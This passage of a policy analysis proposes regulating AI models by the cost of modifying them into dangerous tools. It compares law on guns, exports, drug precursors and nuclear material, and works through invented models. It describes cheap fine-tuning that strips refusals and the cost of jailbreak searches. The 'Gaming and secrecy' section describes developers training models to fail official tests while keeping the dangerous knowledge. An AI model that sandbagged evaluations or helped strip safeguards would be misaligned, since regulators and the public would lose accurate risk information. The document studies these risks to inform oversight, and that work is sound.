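To reach the one-third line, the stranger would have to train the model on more than 5.6 trillion tokens. Like the retraining limit in the 2025 export rule, this line identifies a company that has practically built a new model. Neither measures danger, although the guidelines list systemic risk among the things a modification might change. Training the same model on a trillion tokens of cooking and poetry would use 50,000 times as much computation as removing its refusals, and would probably do much less harm.

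Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for the $330 version despite no longer being able to control it. Under the EU guidelines, the stranger doesn't become a provider. The original provider has to assess the risk of such changes, but once it has done so and published the weights, there may be nobody with a continuing duty that covers the modified copy.

### Substantial modification in product liability

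The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability, with no minimum for the computation or cost involved. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

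A $330 fine-tune could meet this test, since removing refusals increases the risk. But the test's wording about foresight oddly favors careless developers. A developer who fine-tunes its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen that others may do the same. A stranger who later modifies the model could then argue that the modification was not substantial, while a developer who never considered the possibility would find it easier to shift the blame. A court might avoid this result, for instance by asking whether the original model was defective, but a drafter who borrowed the test for AI would do better to leave foresight out.

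The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it would probably not cover a hobbyist who posts a modified model for free. And it compensates people after they are injured, which is of limited use if the harm is an epidemic and the person responsible is anonymous.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open release can argue that the person who misuses a model should answer for it, because that person chose to cause harm, often after deliberately removing a protection. Criminal law already covers the attack. No developer can supervise people it has never met, so making the original developer answer for every stranger's modification would in practice end open release, and the public would lose a good deal.

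Researchers need weights to study how models work inside, and AISI's Model Transparency team relies on access to them. Closed models may become unavailable when their developers retire them, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. The particle physicists also value running models on their own machines because their data never goes to a company.

Security researchers have a more urgent reason to use open-weight models. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (September 2026) that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

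Open weights also lower prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted programming costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. Kapoor and colleagues add that products built on the same model can all fail in the same way, and that open models let more people decide what a model may do. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

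These benefits are substantial, though public weights don't secure all of them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research also needs the training data, and that open models do little about concentration among chip makers. Researchers could also do much of their work after a delay, or with weights shared only with vetted researchers. Neither option suits the Hugging Face case as well, because a company under attack can't wait for approval and needs a tool about as good as the attacker's.

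Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied, according to The Next Web, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. The Firefox exploits support Papadatos's point, at least for the period after a fix is published and before it reaches people's computers.

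The argument for holding the misuser responsible is convincing for fraud or harassment, where police can often find the offender and a court can order compensation. It is much weaker for a biological attack, because no punishment could make up for the harm and an attacker willing to die may not be deterred. When a modified copy has an obvious harmful purpose, whoever modified it is a more promising target for enforcement than the attacker or the original developer. Kapoor and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible to act against the distribution of versions made specifically for fake sexual images. A language model with its refusals removed is less clear-cut, since the person who publishes it may want it for security research, fiction or an assistant that doesn't lecture.

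## Putting the parts together: a draft standard and its difficulties

A legislature could borrow from each of the older bodies of law to regulate AI models by how easily people can modify them. The table compares the American rule on unfinished guns, export controls on products with built-in limits, American rules for mixtures containing drug precursors, and the IAEA's conversion times.

| | Firearms | Exports | Drug precursors | Nuclear material |
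|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Work left before the item can fire | What the product could do if its owner ignored or removed its limits | Concentration, or how readily someone could recover the chemical | Time needed to make bomb components |
| Whose skill they assume | Nobody's in particular (in Britain, a person with household tools and no special skill) | Mostly nobody's, because they calculate from the design | An illegal laboratory of unstated skill | A country with facilities ready and processes tested |
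| Fixed rule or open factors | Eight factors without weights | Mostly numbers, with a few undefined words such as "easily" | Percentages, with individual applications for other products | Published ranges of time |
| Who has to prove the case | The government, if it prosecutes | The exporter, who supplies technical details on request | The manufacturer who wants an exemption | The country declares its material and inspectors check |
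| How they deal with evasion | Count jigs and instructions sold with a part | Disregard operating limits and control the tools that remove limits | End exemptions and list whole families of chemicals | Time inspections to match conversion times and study each country's possible routes |

Only the IAEA describes its reference actor in any detail. The DEA's exemption procedure is a useful model for the burden of proof, because the manufacturer has to justify its claim before selling the product as exempt. None of the four tests limits how much the person doing the conversion may spend, so an AI standard would have to add a spending limit.

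### An illustrative standard

The following draft is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and a legislature would need evidence for each of them.

1. Object: A developer who plans to publish weights must test every set of weights it will publish, without any filter that users could leave off. A developer who hosts a model must test the weights and safeguards together, as they stand on the day of the test.
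2. Modifications: Testers must try jailbreaks, fine-tuning, scaffolding, longer running time and combinations of these, as far as users' access allows. They start from the methods, data and modified copies that are already public. They may not give the model a dangerous answer and then count it as the model's own.
3. Reference actor and budget: Testers assume a technically trained person who has modified models before but has no expertise in weapons. This person may spend $10,000 and four weeks, including failed attempts and the cost of running the model, and may use any other model available to the public.
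4. Threshold: The standard covers a model if this person has at least an even chance of getting it to score 60 out of 100 on the official test. An answer counts only if it is correct and complete enough to use.
5. Baseline: The official test leaves out tasks that the same person could do with the tools available on January 1, 2024. The regulator may still allow the release of a covered model that adds less than 5 points to what the same budget could get from models already available. Models released under this exception do not count as available when the next developer applies.

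A developer could not publish the weights of a covered model unless the exception applied. It could host a covered model if it blocked new jailbreaks within a set time and protected the weights from theft.

The last sentence of the fifth clause is meant to stop a series of small releases from adding up to a large one. It can't stop foreign developers from doing the same, because their models count as available whether or not the regulator approved them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, has a stricter baseline. It excuses a model's output only if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't justify its model's output by showing that a competitor's model already provides the same information.

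The budget could instead be a share of what the original model cost to train, perhaps 0.1%. This would help distinguish modifying a model from building a new one, but an attacker's resources do not grow with the developer's spending. It would also allow only $200 for modifying a model that cost $200,000 to train, so a dangerous model could escape the rule because it was cheap to train.

Another option is a set of tiers of actors, such as a novice with $500, the skilled person in the draft, a professional team with $1 million, and a state with $100 million. The regulator would record the weakest actor who could reach the threshold and set the developer's duties accordingly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used a similar scale to assess twenty ways of governing models while they run, such as monitoring use or verifying which model a company is running. It found none adequate against a highly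 capable state that deploys the model itself. A state tier could therefore help the regulator decide how well a developer must guard its weights, but almost no large model would pass a release test that assumed a state's resources.

The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer before release. Once people are using a model, it makes more sense for the government to justify an order suspending it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the House bill takes this approach to emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. In June, by contrast, the government did not publish its letter to Anthropic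 or its reasons.

### Three invented models

Cedar is a hosted model with classifiers that screen questions and answers. Elm is an open-weight model whose only safeguard is refusal training. Fir is an open-weight model whose developer filtered specialist material out of the training data.

Fine-tuning removes Elm's refusals for $300, and running the model on the test tasks costs another $100. The same fine-tuning raises Fir's score to only 34, because Fir lacks the knowledge the tasks require. An attacker would need a specialist dataset and expert help to raise the score to 60, which would cost $90,000 in all.

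An attacker can reach Cedar only through its developer's servers, so the cost depends on finding a jailbreak. Suppose that each candidate costs $5 to try and one in 5,000 works well enough to reach the threshold. The average cost of finding one is then $25,000, but some attackers will be lucky. A $10,000 search covers 2,000 candidates, and the chance that at least one of them works is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{2000}\approx 33\%$$

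To have a chance *q* of success, the attacker must budget

$$C(q)=\$5\times\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-1/5000)}$$

An even chance costs about $17,300. If the fourth clause required only a one-in-four chance, the cost would be about $7,200 and the standard would cover Cedar.

| | Cedar | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training cost | $500 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Score as released | 4 | 6 | 12 |
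| Best score within $10,000, at even odds | 22 | 74 | 34 |
| Cost to threshold | $17,300 | $400 | $90,000 |
| Result under the draft | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A regulator who tested the models only as released would consider Fir the most dangerous of the three. Under the draft, only Elm is dangerous enough to restrict. But the results for all three depend on choices that reasonable drafters could disagree about.

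| Change to the draft | Cedar | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a 25% chance of success instead of 50% | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Set the budget at 0.1% of training cost | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Raise the budget for published weights to $100,000 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assume that someone has stolen the weights | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Keep the draft, but a rival open model already scores 71 after modification | Not covered | Covered, but the regulator may allow release | Depends on whether the rival can help train it |

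The case for a $100,000 budget is that only one team has to pay to modify published weights, and everyone else can download the result. The row on theft is based on the assumption that removing refusals from Cedar's stolen weights would cost less than $10,000, not counting the cost of stealing them.

The last row shows an awkward consequence of letting the reference actor use other models. The actor could use the rival model to write training material for Fir, which might bring Fir's cost to threshold below $10,000. The standard would then cover Fir because of another company's release. Fir's developer could probably use the exception, though, since Fir would add nothing to what the rival can do.

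### Fair notice

Judge O'Connor found the firearms rule vague because it has no firm threshold for weighing its factors. The draft uses numbers in most places where ATF uses factors, but somebody has to work those numbers out. Kaplow's economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with open standards, whose content officials or judges settle after people have acted. Rules usually take more work to write, but open standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

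Suppose that working out precise numbers costs *F* more than writing an open phrase such as "easily modified", and saves *s* on each later decision. The numbers are worth the expense if

$$N s > F$$

where *N* is the number of decisions made before the regulator has to rewrite them. If *F* is $20 million and *s* is $500,000, the regulator needs more than 40 decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four models a year, the numbers would have to last more than two years to be worth writing, and two years is a long time in AI. The sum looks much better if the rule also applies to the far larger number of companies that adapt and publish existing models.

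*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favours open standards for the most advanced models. In a safety case, the developer presents a structured, evidence-based argument that its model is safe enough. The paper argues that this approach suits a fast-changing industry that outsiders understand poorly, and that it uses the developers' own expertise. It also suggests that regulators could use safety cases to identify good practices, then turn them into precise rules for later models of similar capability. However, the paper says it is unclear whether developers who want to get around the law would find safety cases or rules easier to game.

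Lawmakers can also mix the two. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes nine safety practices from a British government list and considers how specific the requirements for each should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. For the draft standard, Congress could put the five parts in a statute, a regulator could set the budget and the passing score, and a technical body could maintain the test. The House bill similarly gives a new Commerce official 180 days to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification".

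Delegation does not give developers fair notice until the regulator publishes its numbers, so criminal penalties should apply only after that. A developer could also ask for a ruling before release, as gun manufacturers do with ATF. The House bill is much vaguer about what counts as enough protection. Its independent assessors would decide whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

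### Falling costs and retesting

A model that passes the test this year may fail it next year because someone has found a cheaper way to modify it. If the cost to threshold is now *C*, the budget is *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the standard will cover the model after

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

If costs halve every year, this takes about nine and a half months for Cedar and a little over three years for Fir. If they fall tenfold every year, it takes about three months for Cedar and eleven months for Fir. A rough comparison suggests that the price of removing refusals fell faster than tenfold a year between 2023 and 2024, though the cost of specialist data may fall more slowly.

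The regulator can use the formula to schedule retests of hosted models, much as the IAEA uses conversion times to schedule inspections. Cedar would need its next test within nine months, or sooner if someone published a new attack method. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for AI regulation calls for continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A developer whose model fails a retest can improve the safeguards and try again.

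Retesting Fir would do nothing about the copies already in circulation, so its developer needs a margin at the time of release. To keep the cost above the budget for *h* years, the cost on the day of release must be more than

$$B\,r^{h}$$

If costs halve every year and the legislature wants five years of protection, the threshold is $320,000, and Fir fails because modifying it costs only $90,000. If costs fall tenfold every year, the threshold is $1 billion. Defenders of open release could fairly call a threshold that high a ban. A sensible upper limit would be the cost of training an equally dangerous model from scratch, because publishing a model that costs more than that to modify doesn't make it easier for anyone to obtain a dangerous one.

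A developer who met the requirement at the time shouldn't face penalties if costs later fall faster than expected. The House bill protects developers in a similar way, since a new threshold would apply only to obligations that arise at least 180 days after its publication. But the bill lets the regulator only raise its thresholds for training compute and company size. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. A regulator might lower it because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, or raise it if evidence shows that the covered models pose little risk or if the burden on smaller companies grows. A regulator who could only raise the threshold would have no remedy if dangerous models became cheap to train.

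### Gaming and secrecy

A developer who knows the test can prepare for it. It could train a model to give wrong answers to the official questions while leaving related knowledge intact, which would lower the score without removing the danger. It could also build a defence against the particular fine-tuning methods testers use, since defences such as TAR and SEAM have resisted some attacks much better than others.

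The best protection is to let independent testers choose their attacks after studying the model, and to keep changing the questions. Testers would need more access than they usually get now. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, including auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Under the House bill, an assessor would lose its licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete, which gives it a reason to update them.

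Developers can also weaken a standard together. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their policies could all become looser if one company took more risk. The fixed date in the draft's baseline prevents this from changing which models are covered, although the exception for small additions partly reintroduces the problem.

Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder, but the US government has kept much more secret than that. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models by its August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them. The framework was still unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which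 models were covered. Companies can't aim just below a threshold they have never seen, but this much secrecy has the same drawbacks as the NSA's classified hacking tests.

A school exam is a better model, because students know the syllabus, the passing mark and the time allowed, but not the questions. A regulator could likewise publish the reference actor, the budget, the passing score and the grading method, and release old questions once it had replaced them. For biological weapons, even old questions might be too dangerous to publish, so outsiders would have to rely on reviewers with security clearances.

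### Useful knowledge and small developers

Filtering makes Fir harder to misuse, but it may make the model less useful to a vaccine researcher who needs the removed material. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering caused almost no loss on general tests, but those tests don't measure what a specialist would miss. Filtering is hardly an option for limiting a model's hacking ability.

The draft therefore doesn't require any developer to withhold knowledge. Fir's developer could publish the filtered weights and host a fuller version for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Researchers would have to spend time getting approval, which may be hard for those without a well-known employer. A legislature could make this easier by setting a deadline for decisions and allowing appeals.

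Testing is another expense. The computing is fairly cheap if testers begin with the least expensive modification and stop when the model reaches the threshold. Elm's testers could stop after spending $400, but Fir's would have to spend the whole $10,000 budget before concluding that the model had passed. The computing bill is therefore highest for developers who claim that their models are hard to modify, which seems fair because they benefit from the claim. Expert graders and a secure network would probably cost much more than the computing.

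The House bill spares smaller companies its heavier duties. A developer would have to publish a safety framework only if, over three years, its revenues exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a continuing independent assessment only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that general thresholds based on the developer seem undesirable at present. Elm is one reason to doubt such thresholds, since it cost only $5 million to train and is the easiest of the three models to make dangerous.

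Free testing by a public laboratory would be fairer to small developers than an exemption, but it would depend on the laboratory's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staff and tools. If developers had to wait for the result instead, an underfunded laboratory would delay every small company in the queue.

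### Training compute as a trigger

A regulator can't measure how easily people can modify a model until the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training computation is the best available first filter because it can be estimated before training begins, tends to rise with capability, and is easy to calculate. Companies that rent out computers could help verify how much a developer used. Models that use more computation also cost more to train, so a high threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to comply.

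They don't think training compute should determine what protections a model needs, because it is only a rough guide to capability and an even rougher one to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also concludes that compute thresholds may work best as an easy first screen, partly because developers are moving computation from training to running models.

In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators rely on figures developers report about themselves, and that the thresholds stay fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models go from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations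 in about 20 months.

A more basic problem for a standard based on modification is that the dangerous step uses almost no computation. Heim and Koessler calculate that a single A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. That is about two millionths of 10<sup>26</sup>, and more than the $330 job in the earlier example needed to remove the refusals from a trillion-parameter model. The House bill counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards its threshold, while Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out because it usually adds only about 1%. Neither method would detect the removal of refusals.

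A compute threshold can also select the wrong models for testing. If a dollar buys 10<sup>18</sup> operations of training, Cedar used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Fir 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and Elm 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> selects only Cedar, and the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> adds Fir. Elm, the only model the draft would restrict, falls below both. The numbers are invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

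The standard should probably have two triggers. Developers would notify the regulator before any training run above a compute threshold, which gives officials time to prepare. Anyone planning to publish weights would also run a cheap, harmless test of general scientific and programming ability, and a high score would lead to the full test, whatever the model cost to train. The House bill already treats publishing a model's weights, or letting users fine-tune it, as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. Both changes suddenly make modification cheaper, so they are good times to test. But the bill applies this only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

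### Graded hazard levels

The draft divides models into two groups, but several proposals from 2026 would use more than two. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in November, would have NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. Each level of the scale would have its own required safeguards. The framework is modelled on nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories handling dangerous microbes.

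The framework doesn't specify whether a model's level depends on what it does as released or after modification. Its design suggests the latter, because the level determines which safeguards a developer needs and so shouldn't depend on the safeguards already in place. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to refuse, get a low rating, and use that rating to avoid stronger protection. Officials should rate the model with its removable safeguards off, then check whether the remaining protections suit that level. Cedar's classifiers and monitoring might pass that check, but Elm would have no safeguards left to assess.

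*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain, divides access to models into three tiers. The first is for learning and can include open weights. The second is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that increase with capability. The third is for the most capable models. Only vetted organizations could use these, and nobody could publish their weights. An independent body would rate each model on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier on any of these would apply. Training computation could set a minimum tier but could not justify a lower one, so Elm's small training run would not lower its tier.

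Toh and Jain also ask whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. If someone has shown that they don't, the model gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier until its developer provides better evidence. This test is close to a standard based on modification, but it doesn't limit the attacker's budget. With enough money an attacker can defeat any safeguard, so Elm and Fir would both fail, although Fir costs 225 times as much to make dangerous. Specifying a reference actor and budget would separate the two models.

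Other scales grade different things. The Frontier Model Forum's system, which Ferreira described, rates jailbreaks, and the House bill sorts developers by size. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, has an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks. The same product could get a low rating on one scale and a high one on another, and officials would need to know which rating triggers which duty.

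The tiers of reference actor suggested earlier would serve as a scale. Elm would get the most serious grade, because a skilled person could modify it for $400 and novices could then download the result. Cedar and Fir would share a lower grade, because modifying either takes a professional team's budget. But only Cedar's developer could still respond to a successful attack. The regulator would therefore also have to record whether the developer still controls the model, and require a larger margin when the developer does not.
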